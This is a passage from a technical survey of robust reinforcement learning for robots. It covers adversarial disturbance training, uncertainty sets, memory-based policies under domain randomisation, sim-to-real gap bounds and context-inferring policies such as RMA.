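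In experiments where the researchers moved the puck in the middle of an episode, only the policy with the largest α coped with big displacements. On simulated robots with changed masses, maximum-entropy training with a large α did about as well as, or better than, two methods designed for robustness. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded almost every time for small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that.

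Adding the same amount of noise to every action of an ordinary policy does not have this effect. In a navigation task, such noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into costly areas. The maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly in open space. Learning several ways to do a task can help only if one of them still works under the new dynamics. If a robot needs twice the torque to carry a load, slight variations on its usual gait will not supply it.

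### The cost of caution

The usual objection to robust objectives is that they produce timid policies, like the delivery robot that creeps across dry concrete. Nilim and El Ghaoui accept that this can happen, and blame badly chosen uncertainty sets. Giving every transition probability its own interval, they argue, describes statistical error poorly and can lead to very conservative policies. They recommend sets that contain only the distributions reasonably compatible with the data. If f(s′) is the observed frequency of each next state, the set consists of every p for which

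Σ f(s′) · log( f(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ β,

and β depends on the desired level of confidence.

Suppose the risky action from the earlier example succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. At 95% confidence, using the standard large-sample approximation, its success probability could be as low as 0.50. Its worst-case value is then 5, so the robust agent chooses the safe action. After 80 successes in 100 trials, the lower limit rises to about 0.71 and the worst-case value to about 7.1. The agent now chooses the risky action, because its earlier caution was due to a lack of data. Grand-Clément notes that if the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return with at least that probability.

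This reply is weaker for zero-shot transfer, because the agent has no data from the test context. Engineers can measure the friction of a thousand other floors, but the uncertainty set then has to cover the differences between floors, which do not shrink with more measurements. EPOpt has an optional second stage that narrows the distribution with data from the target, but the result is then no longer zero-shot. In a simulated test that began with a badly wrong distribution, five episodes of target data were enough to produce a policy that hopped without falling.

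A second reply is to be less strict about the worst case. One way is to train on the worst tenth of episodes, which reduced the mean return by only 5% in the hopper experiment. Another is to minimise the maximum regret.

Memory can further reduce the loss of return. Grand-Clément describes an agent that chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, but the agent does not know which is which. The best memoryless policy chooses at random and guarantees a return of 2.4 when γ is 0.9. A policy with memory guarantees 4.3 by choosing at random once, seeing the result and making the right choice from then on.

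## Adversarial training

The robust Bellman equation assumes a worst-case opponent. For a walking robot, nobody can calculate this opponent's choices exactly, but a second neural network can learn to approximate them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, RARL. It borrows from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand the worst disturbances.

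### Mismatch as an extra force

A robot in unfamiliar dynamics moves as if an extra force were acting on it. If the floor has more friction than in training, for example, the extra force opposes the motion of its feet. Pinto and colleagues therefore train the agent in a single simulated context while an adversary pushes it. They argue that an agent that can withstand the most damaging pushes should also cope with a different mass or friction, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that might change.

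At each time step, the agent and the adversary both see the state and act at the same time. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. The aim is to find

max over the agent's policy of [ min over the adversary's policy of E[ Σ r(s, a, w) ] ],

where a is the agent's action and w the adversary's force. Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the agent against it for several updates.
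2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary for several updates to lower the agent's return.
3. Repeat until the policies settle or the training budget runs out.

The designer chooses where the forces act and sets a limit on their strength. Raising the limit has a similar effect to using a smaller CVaR fraction, because the agent trains on worse episodes. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

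The experiments used five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swimming, and moving forward with HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies from different random starting points and compared RARL with TRPO, the standard algorithm that RARL builds on. Some of the adversary's tactics were easy to interpret. For example, it pushed Hopper backwards in the air and pulled upwards when the foot touched the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

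With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,093 and 5,418 for the best TRPO policy. The best policies were about equal on the other three tasks. The researchers then changed the mass in four tasks and the friction in three. Their curves show that the TRPO policies lost return quickly as friction moved away from its training value, while the RARL policies lost less. RARL also did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The TRPO policies had trained without any variation, so these results show that an adversary is better than no preparation, but not that it is better than domain randomisation.

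### What a force can imitate

A simple calculation shows how far the idea can go. Suppose a motor pushes a block of mass m with force u. If the block were heavier by Δm, its acceleration would be u / (m + Δm). An adversary can give the original block the same acceleration by adding the force

w = −u · Δm / (m + Δm).

The adversary needs half the motor's force to imitate a doubled mass. If it is limited to a quarter of the motor's full force, it can imitate at most a one-third increase in mass while the motor runs at full force.

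On a legged robot, a load also presses down, so it matters where the adversary can push. RARL's adversary for Hopper acts only on the foot, so it cannot reproduce a weight on the torso. An adversary that acts through the robot's motors cannot add weight, because joint motors only push parts of the robot against each other.

Lower friction is easier to imitate, using a sideways push on the foot. If the foot presses on the floor with force N, reducing the friction coefficient from μ₀ to μ₁ removes up to (μ₀ − μ₁) · N of grip, and the push can cancel the same amount. For a 19 kg robot standing on one foot, a drop from 0.4 to 0.25 removes up to about 28 newtons of grip.

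Delay is harder for the adversary to imitate. If each command takes effect one step late, the adversary must apply a force equal to the previous action minus the current one. When the agent switches from full power forwards to full power backwards, that force is twice the motor's maximum. The adversary would also need to know the previous action, which is not part of the state in RARL. This is a serious gap, since delay was one of the quantities that mattered most in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment.

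An adversary that applies forces can also create dynamics that no single context could produce, for example by making the robot seem heavy at one step and light at the next. Rectangular uncertainty sets have the same problem. Adversarial attacks on the agent's observations, which *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes from destabilising forces, do not change the dynamics.

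Some evidence from a real robot arm suggests that applying forces during training can substitute for modelling mismatched dynamics. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained memoryless policies in simulation, either with domain randomisation or with random forces on the robot and the objects. They then tested the policies on the real arm, which had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, or tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a target. The table gives the success rates from 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and seven for sliding.

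| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |

Random forces were also easier to set up, with 7 to 13 settings that took a few hours to tune, compared with 31 to 67 settings and several days for domain randomisation. But the domain-randomised policy completed only 55% of the pushes in its own simulator, so part of its weak result comes from poor learning rather than poor transfer. Because the forces were random, the experiment supports using forces but does not show that an adversary is needed to choose them.

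### One adversary or several

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that an agent can learn the habits of a single adversary. In their example, a robot walks east while the adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, it still leans and may fall over. Adding random noise to the adversary's actions doesn't help much. With a little noise, the robot can still counter the average wind, and with a lot, the gusts cancel out over time, so the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

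Their remedy is to train several adversaries, each starting from different random weights. The algorithm picks one at random at the start of each episode. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it was picked for. If the agent becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can exploit the weakness.

The researchers tested this by pairing agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against the others. Agents trained against three generally did well against all of them.

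They then tested the agents under changed dynamics, using Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. The adversaries added their own actions to the agent's, limited to a quarter of the agent's range. In each of eight held-out tests, some surfaces had the highest friction in a chosen range and the rest had the lowest. The researchers had used contexts from the same range to choose the training settings, so the tests contained new combinations of friction but no new values. The domain-randomised agents had trained on this range, with one friction multiplier for all surfaces. The table shows the average returns over ten training runs.

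| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return here, but on the contexts used to choose the settings it lowered the return from 1,182 to 1,094. It made almost no difference for HalfCheetah. Several adversaries were clearly better than one for Hopper, but not for Ant. In a separate comparison of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, the held-out score peaked at about three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that with more adversaries, each one gets too little training.

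On Hopper, training against three adversaries and domain randomisation gave almost the same average score, but very different scores on individual tests. The agent trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five tests but only about 600 in the other three, hardly more than an agent trained without an adversary. The domain-randomised agent scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. Domain randomisation therefore did far better in the worst case, although adversarial training is the method designed for it. The adversarially trained agent probably scored low in three tests because its adversaries act through the motors and cannot imitate every change in friction.

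On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did worse than no preparation. The agent had learned to run well at very low friction and gave up performance at other friction levels. When the researchers moved the range of friction multipliers from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The adversarial methods did not depend on the choice of range, because they never used the range in training.

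These results are much less favourable to a single adversary than those of Pinto and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL may have benefited from forces on carefully chosen parts of the body, but a later comparison casts doubt on this. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used RARL's kind of forces and trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL clearly outperformed plain TRPO only on Hopper, where it scored 0.54 against TRPO's 0.42 on a normalised scale. The scores were 0.19 and 0.16 on HalfCheetah, and 0.34 and 0.36 on Walker2d.

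In this comparison, the population method scored only 0.43 on an undisturbed Walker2d, about half the score of plain TRPO. Dong and colleagues propose training only against the worst few adversaries in the group, much as EPOpt trains on the worst episodes. The agent still concentrates on difficult opponents, but no single extreme one determines what it learns. With this change, the scores against a new adversary rose to 0.84, 0.52 and 0.68.

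### When the adversary outpaces the agent

Early in training, an agent can barely stand, so even a weak adversary can knock it over. If the adversary improves faster than the agent, every episode ends in failure and the agent learns nothing, as happened in Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which RARL was unstable even on linear-quadratic problems, where the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. These problems have exact solutions when there is no adversary. A policy that looks sound can also fail against a new adversary. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), a RARL agent performed well under the original dynamics, but in some systems it lost control under adversarial disturbances, while controllers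 with a mathematical stability guarantee stayed stable.

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) found similar problems with a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes. The adversary could alter the acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum, and it nearly always used the full 20%. Some agents became too cautious or never recovered from early failures, while others adapted to the constant maximum disturbance and performed badly with anything else.

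The researchers gave the adversary a bonus for staying below its limit, which encouraged it to use more force only when weak disturbances stopped working. They also trained each side against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In tests with a slower steering response or a different axle distance, most of the adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training. Only the two changes together made the car safer, and they slightly reduced its return.

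### Restraining the adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, restrict the adversary to the agent's own actions. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the robot always carries out the mixture

(1 − α) · a + α · w,

where w is now the adversary's action. They compare the replacement version to sudden pushes and the mixture to a constant opposing force, such as extra mass. The designer only has to choose α, not an uncertainty set. For the replacement version, they also prove that training converges to the best worst-case policy, provided that the problem is small enough to solve exactly.

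This guarantee doesn't cover a heavier robot, which moves differently at every step, whereas under replacement the original dynamics still apply at each step with probability 1 − α. The evidence on mass is therefore only experimental. With α at 0.1, both versions beat ordinary training on most simulated tasks, often even when nothing in the simulation was changed. On the pole-balancing task, however, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for this task, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit it.

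Another approach is to start with a clumsy adversary. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, make the adversary choose force w in state s with a probability proportional to

exp( −J(s, w) / τ ),

where J(s, w) is the agent's expected return after that force and τ is a temperature. Suppose one push would leave the agent with a return of 10 and another with 20. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, at 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 almost always. Training begins with a high temperature, and the algorithm lowers it only as far as it can while keeping the agent's return above a chosen threshold.

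Across 15 simulated tasks, this method was 49% more robust to changes such as mass and friction than ordinary training with SAC, while RARL was 10% more robust. Against a newly trained adversary, this method did 4% better than SAC and RARL did 6% worse. A variant that gradually raised the adversary's maximum force but left the adversary fully rational was 3% less robust than SAC, so it seems to matter how the adversary becomes more dangerous. These tests used deliberately strong forces, which probably made the comparison harder for the methods without a gradual start.

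Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead make the adversary pay for the force it uses. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the ratio

E[ Σ γᵗ · cₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ · ‖wₜ‖² ],

where cₜ is the cost to the agent at step t, such as the distance of a pole from upright, and wₜ is the force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The method resembles H∞ control but has no formal guarantee of robustness.

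The ratio method was tested on a single pendulum and on a double pendulum, two linked poles balanced on a cart, with 20 training runs per method. During training on the double pendulum, the adversary could use a force of up to 5. The tests then applied a constant force or changed the poles' masses. The table gives the average cost, where lower is better, for the ratio method and for the best of six others.

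| Double-pendulum test | Ratio method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | 1.28 (random forces) |
| Light lower pole, heavy upper pole | 6.17 | 1.65 (action replacement) |

The ratio method's advantage is large up to a force of 4, where the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with this method and in at least 54% with its main competitors. With changed masses, it had the lowest cost in eight of the nine combinations, even though domain randomisation had trained on the full range of masses. Its average lead over random forces could be due to chance.

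On the single pendulum, the ratio method had no advantage. Its cost without any force was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for ordinary training. Domain randomisation performed best when the masses were changed. These differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most when it could otherwise easily cause a fall that ends the episode. Results from two pendulums are too little evidence to tell whether this would hold for a legged robot.

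### When to use an adversary

An adversary is most useful when the dangerous disturbances are rare or depend on timing. A random push seldom hits a robot when it is least stable, but an adversary can learn to push at that moment. It can also help when the designer cannot list the physical quantities that might change but knows roughly where unexpected forces would act. In either case, the adversary needs some constraints, and the finished policy should be tested against newly trained adversaries, because a good score against the adversary it trained with may only mean that it has learned to counter that one.

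If the likely changes are a handful of known quantities such as load and friction, random sampling is usually the better choice. Training is more stable, and the sampling can include delays and sensor noise, which are hard to imitate with forces. Mehta and colleagues avoided a zero-sum game in their learned sampler partly because such games tend to make training less stable. Random forces are easy to add, and any learned adversary should have to outperform them. On the real arm, random forces did at least as well as domain randomisation, whereas the experiments with learned adversaries described here were all in simulation.

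Random sampling also suits a policy with memory better, because the context usually stays fixed for the whole episode, whereas an adversary that keeps changing its pushes gives the policy much less to identify. A population of adversaries falls between the two, since the policy faces the same adversary for the whole episode, but Vinitsky and colleagues used memoryless agents, which could not tell which adversary they were facing.

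## Why memory matters: the theory of randomised training

A policy can cope with unknown dynamics in two ways. It can act in a way that is tolerable in every context, like the delivery robot that walks slowly on all three floors. Or it can identify its context and act accordingly, which usually takes memory. Domain randomisation can produce either kind of policy, and their returns can differ widely, as a small example shows.

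### Two buttons

An agent on a line has a left button and a right button. In half of all episodes, the buttons are reversed. An episode lasts 10 steps, and the agent scores 1 for every step in which it moves right. It cannot see its position, but it receives its score after each press.

A memoryless policy receives the same observation at every step, so it can only press right with some fixed probability q. It earns 10q with normal buttons and 10(1 − q) with reversed ones, which averages 5 whatever q is. A policy with memory can press right once, keep pressing right if that scores, and otherwise switch to left.

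| Policy | Normal buttons | Reversed buttons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Press at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Press right, switch if that fails | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Knows the context from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No policy without prior knowledge of the context can average more than 9.5, because the first press is a guess. A robust objective would not help a memoryless policy, which can guarantee a return of at most 5. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the policy with memory would still lose at most one point, while any memoryless policy would lose 500 on average.

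### Latent Markov decision processes

The button game is a small latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for a contextual MDP with M possible contexts, where the agent does not see which context it is in. Chen and colleagues model domain randomisation as a latent MDP because an agent faces the same kind of problem in a simulator that draws a new friction for each episode.

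The best policy for a latent MDP generally depends on the history, which contains evidence about the context. The agent's belief, the probability it should assign to each context, changes after every action a and next state s′:

P(c | h, a, s′) ∝ P(c | h) · T(s′ | s, a, c)

If the reward also depends on the context, the reward is evidence about the context in the same way. In the button game, the belief that the buttons are normal starts at one half, and a single press moves it to 0 or 1. The best policy needs only the current state, the belief and the number of steps left, so its memory doesn't have to store the whole episode.

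Memory can even decide whether a controller works at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1.

Here x is the distance from a target and u is the control. Without control, the distance grows by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear rule u = k · x makes it shrink only if a + k lies between −1 and 1, which requires a negative k in one context and a positive k in the other. But the rule uₜ = −0.21 · xₜ₋₁, which uses the previous position, works in both. If a is positive, x tends to keep its sign from one step to the next, and if a is negative, x tends to alternate. The correction therefore opposes the growth in either case, although the rule never calculates a.

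In a harder test, the researchers trained one linear controller for ten inverted pendulums with different masses and lengths. The cost fell substantially only once the controller used the five most recent states.

In another of their examples, which is closer to the buttons, the direction in which the control pushes is unknown. No linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilise both contexts. The agent needs a nonlinear rule, such as pushing once and then choosing a direction based on the result. Recurrent networks and other architectures that give a policy memory can represent such rules.

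### The value and cost of exploring

In the button game, the agent loses little by exploring because its first press is both a test and an attempt to score. Suppose instead that a wrong press loses 5 points, and that a third button takes one step to press and lights a lamp showing how the other two are wired. Guessing earns an average of (1 − 5) / 2 = −2 on the first step and 9 on the rest, or 7 in total. Using the lamp earns 0 on the first step and 9 on the rest, or 9 in total, so it is the better choice.

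An agent that knew the wiring would never use the lamp, so training a specialist for each context and imitating the specialists would not teach an agent to use it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment.

Exploring is not always worthwhile, however. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the policy with the best average reward never runs a useful test. With episodes of 100 steps, their construction has 405 equally likely contexts. A safe action always earns 0.5 points per step. A risky action earns less than 0.25 points in 404 contexts and 1 point in the last. Trying the risky action once loses at least 0.25 points in each of the 404 contexts, or 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 points in the last context. The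 best average policy therefore always takes the safe action, and if the real environment is the last context, it earns 50 points out of a possible 100. If one try is enough to identify the last context, the test always raises the average reward in episodes longer than 404 steps, because the agent has more time to use what it learns.

### Implicit partial observability

Memory can help even when the agent sees the context. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to label pictures of clothing. It guessed until it was right and lost a point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the label, so the problem is fully observed, and the best policy in training is to give the correct label at once. On a new picture, a standard algorithm's policy either guessed correctly or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. A policy that ruled out each label that proved wrong performed as well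 in training and better on new pictures.

A finite set of training contexts leaves the agent unsure how new ones behave, so part of the environment is effectively hidden from it. The researchers call this implicit partial observability. They model it as an "epistemic POMDP", in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn from those compatible with the training data. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return at test time.

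Suppose an agent must guess the label of a picture until it is right, and the picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent with memory can guess "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", making 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, the best policy guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. It therefore guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Always guessing "shirt" would never end the episode if the picture showed a coat.

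The same reasoning applies to a robot that can measure friction. If it has trained only at coefficients above 0.4, it can measure a coefficient of 0.25 but cannot predict from that how its gait will work. It still has to observe the results of its first steps.

A memoryless policy can get some of the benefit of memory by choosing actions at random, but the amount of randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy training, which encourages randomness regardless of what the agent knows, can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their method trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises disagreement between them. It beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. This supports their account of the problem, but because the method has no memory, the results don't show how much memory would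 add.

### Bounds on the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is its regret in the real context c*:

Gap(π) = J*(c*) − J(π, c*)

With reversed buttons, for example, the switching policy has a gap of 1. Chen and colleagues ask how fast this gap can grow with H, the number of steps in an episode. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the real environment is one of the simulator's contexts, and that training finds the best history-dependent policy for a uniform distribution over those contexts. They also assume that the fastest route from any state to any other takes at most D steps on average.

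The gap is smallest when the simulator has a finite number M of contexts and these are clearly different. For any two contexts, there must be at least one action in one state for which the probabilities of the next states differ by a total of at least δ. For the dry and icy floors in the first section, with slip rates of 10% and 90%, that total is 0.8 for slipping plus 0.8 for not slipping, or 1.6. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap then grows no faster than the cube of log H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* later improved this to log H itself, with a bound proportional to

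D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(S / δ²) / δ⁴,

where S is the number of states. Once the agent has identified the context, it loses almost nothing more, so a longer episode adds little to the gap.

If some contexts are nearly the same, the agent may never tell them apart. The bound is then proportional to

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ).

Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long at most doubles this bound, so the bound per step falls by at least half. To see where the square root comes from, suppose the agent loses ε points per step when it acts for the wrong context. Telling the two contexts apart from noisy rewards takes roughly 1/ε² steps, so the agent loses about 1/ε points by then. If the episode is too short for that, the agent loses at most εH. The worst case is ε = 1/√H, where both amounts equal √H. In an episode of 10,000 steps, that means losing 0.01 points per step and about 100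 points in total.

Chen and colleagues prove that, when episodes are long enough, every history-dependent policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) for some set of M contexts and some choice of the real one. This lower bound grows with H at the same rate as the upper bound, apart from the logarithm, but is smaller by a factor of about M√D.

The gap can also grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate, when mistakes are permanent. In the researchers' example, the agent's first action commits it to one of M paths. Only one path leads to any reward, and nothing at the start shows which. With ten paths, nine agents out of ten earn nothing for the whole episode. They can use memory to recognise their mistake, but they cannot undo it. The floorball shot in Arndt and colleagues' experiment is similar.

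The gap can also be linear when the training distribution gives too little weight to contexts like the real one, as in the example with 405 contexts. If the simulator never samples contexts close to the real one, training does not optimise the policy for them.

### The reduction behind the bounds

It is hard to analyse the trained policy directly, because all one knows about it is that it has the highest average return. Chen and colleagues get around this with a simple argument. Suppose someone can describe a base policy whose gap is at most C in each of the M contexts. Then the trained policy's gap is at most MC in every context:

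1. The base policy's average gap over the M contexts is at most C.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return. The best attainable returns do not depend on the policy, so it also has the lowest average gap, which is therefore at most C.
3. Its M gaps add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so no single one can exceed MC.

For the buttons, M is 2. Suppose the base policy chooses its first button at random and switches if that fails. It loses half a point on average in either context, so C is 0.5 and the trained policy's gap can be at most 1. Training may well produce the policy that always starts with the right button, since it has the same average return of 9.5. Its gap is 0 with normal buttons and 1, the maximum, with reversed ones. The factor M is therefore sometimes unavoidable, because training on the average return does not control how losses are divided between contexts,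 and they may all fall on one.

The argument also works if every policy is memoryless, but the bound is then of little use. The best memoryless base policy for the buttons has a gap of 5 in each context, so the bound is 10, which is the largest possible loss. Memory matters because it allows a base policy with a small C.

When the contexts are clearly different, the researchers' base policy works by elimination. It takes two candidate contexts and finds the state and action for which their predictions differ most. To reach that state while the dynamics are unknown, it tries the best route under each candidate in turn. It then repeats the action many times and discards the candidate that fits the results less well. When one candidate is left, it follows the best policy for that context.

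This would waste time if two contexts were almost identical. For that case, the base policy optimistically acts as if it were in whichever remaining context has the highest attainable reward per step. It discards that context only when the observed transitions differ too much from the predicted ones. If the assumption is wrong but the rewards are as good as expected, the policy doesn't need to correct it.

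With a continuous quantity such as friction, the probability of drawing exactly the real value is zero, so M has to be replaced. Let p be the probability that training draws a context within distance ε of the real one. The average gap over these nearby contexts is at most C/p, so at least one of them has a gap no larger than that. If returns change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap in the real context is at most

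C / p + 2Lε.

Chen and colleagues give this bound with Lε in place of 2Lε and require smoothness only for the trained policy's return. But the best attainable return must also be smooth. Otherwise the real environment could have a way to earn reward that none of its neighbours has, and the policy would never learn to look for it. Very wide randomisation ranges weaken the guarantee because they make p small.

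### How realistic the assumptions are

The real environment rarely matches any simulated one exactly, and being close may not be enough. Suppose the real robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something impossible in the simulator and earning nothing afterwards. Over 1,000 steps, it loses about 37% of its return on average. Safety limits are even more sensitive to mismatch. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulated environment is arbitrarily close to the real one, yet the randomised policy breaks a safety limit in reality. The most rewarding action is slightly less dangerous in the simulators than in reality, and no choice of training distribution corrects this.

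Training may also fail to find the best policy. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* that calculating it is PSPACE-hard even when every context is known exactly, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. Learning it by trial and error can be just as hard. Kwon and colleagues prove that some latent MDPs require at least on the order of (SA)ᴹ episodes, where S, A and M are the numbers of states, actions and contexts. With ten states, two actions and ten contexts, that is about ten trillion episodes. These are worst cases, and Kwon and colleagues also show that learning becomes manageable if the contexts are different enough. Fujinami and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training finds the best linear controller with a fixed amount of memory if the systems are similar and training starts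 from a controller that stabilises all of them.

If training ends with a policy whose average return is η below the best, the reduction gives a bound of M(C + η) instead of MC. With 100 contexts, an average shortfall of one point could come from a loss of 100 points in a single context. A good average score in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the policy is close to the best one in the real environment.

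The episode must also be long enough for the agent to identify the context and then make use of it. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues show that efficient learning needs episodes of at least about log(M / ε) / δ² steps, where ε is the acceptable loss as a fraction of the maximum return. They require every action in every state to distinguish the contexts, which is stricter than the condition in the 2021 analysis, and they define δ as half the total difference in probabilities. For ten contexts and a 1% loss, the formula gives about 11 steps when δ is 0.8, as on the dry and icy floors, and about 690 steps when δ is 0.1. Practical methods often rely on such a condition too. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, explicitly assume that a fixed number of transitions is enough to identify the context approximately. Whether this holds can depend on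 the agent's route. In Smirnov and colleagues' grid world, for example, the hidden wind has no effect along one wall.

The general bounds give a meaningful guarantee only for far longer episodes. With D and M both equal to 10 and a constant factor of 1, the square-root bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 steps per second. The bounds describe how the loss grows with episode length, but not how well a particular robot will do in its first minute.

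According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap of domain randomisation assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robots use continuous commands. Theory for continuous commands does exist for linear systems, but walking and grasping are not linear. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that in linear systems, domain randomisation makes the best possible use of data in the limit of large samples.

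How well a policy can recover from errors depends on the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which can return to any position in a short time. A walking robot, however, may be unable to get up after a fall, and a car cannot undo a crash. For these tasks, a policy has to explore with actions that are safe in every plausible context, such as a short, flat step on a floor that might be icy. A policy with memory can then use the results of those actions to judge when a longer stride is safe.

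## Policies that infer the dynamics while acting

When a robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement also depends on the load, the floor and the state of the motors. The difference between command and result is therefore evidence about this context, and a policy can respond to it while its weights stay fixed. In most designs, a second network called a context encoder converts the last few states and actions into a short list of numbers. The policy receives these numbers as an extra input, so it chooses different actions when they change.

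### Estimating physical parameters

The most direct approach is to estimate the physical parameters themselves. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, did this with a method called UP-OSI, which has two parts. The universal policy π(s, c) receives the true context c, such as a friction coefficient, while it trains in a simulator. A second network φ then learns to predict c from a history h, which contains the current state and the last three states and actions. Its training minimises

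Σ ‖φ(h) − c‖², with the sum over recorded histories.

After training, φ makes a new estimate at every time step, and the policy acts as if the estimate were true.

At first, the combination did much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. All the histories in φ's training data came from a policy that was given the true parameters. Once the policy used φ's estimates instead, a small error led to a slightly wrong action, which produced a history unlike the training data and then a larger error. The researchers therefore ran the policy on φ's estimates, labelled the resulting histories with the true parameters and trained φ again. After three to five rounds, UP-OSI did almost as well as the policy with the true parameters on four simulated tasks.

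In one of these tasks, a one-legged robot hopped along a track whose friction coefficient was 0.9 except on a patch between 20 and 30 metres. When the patch had a coefficient of 0.55, the estimate changed as the robot reached it, although friction had never changed within a training episode. A universal policy given 0.9 throughout did worse.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The tasks in UP-OSI had at most four unknown quantities. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, described the context of a four-legged robot with 17: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, avoids estimating all of these separately:

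1. In simulation, an encoder compresses the 17 numbers into a vector z of eight. The policy receives the robot's state, its previous action and z. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z only has to contain what matters for choosing actions.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its prediction. The simulated robot walks using ẑ, so the module trains on the consequences of its own errors.
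3. On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second. The policy chooses actions 100 times a second, using the latest ẑ.

This is privileged training, which uses information only the simulator can provide. The robot itself needs only its joint, tilt and foot-contact sensors.

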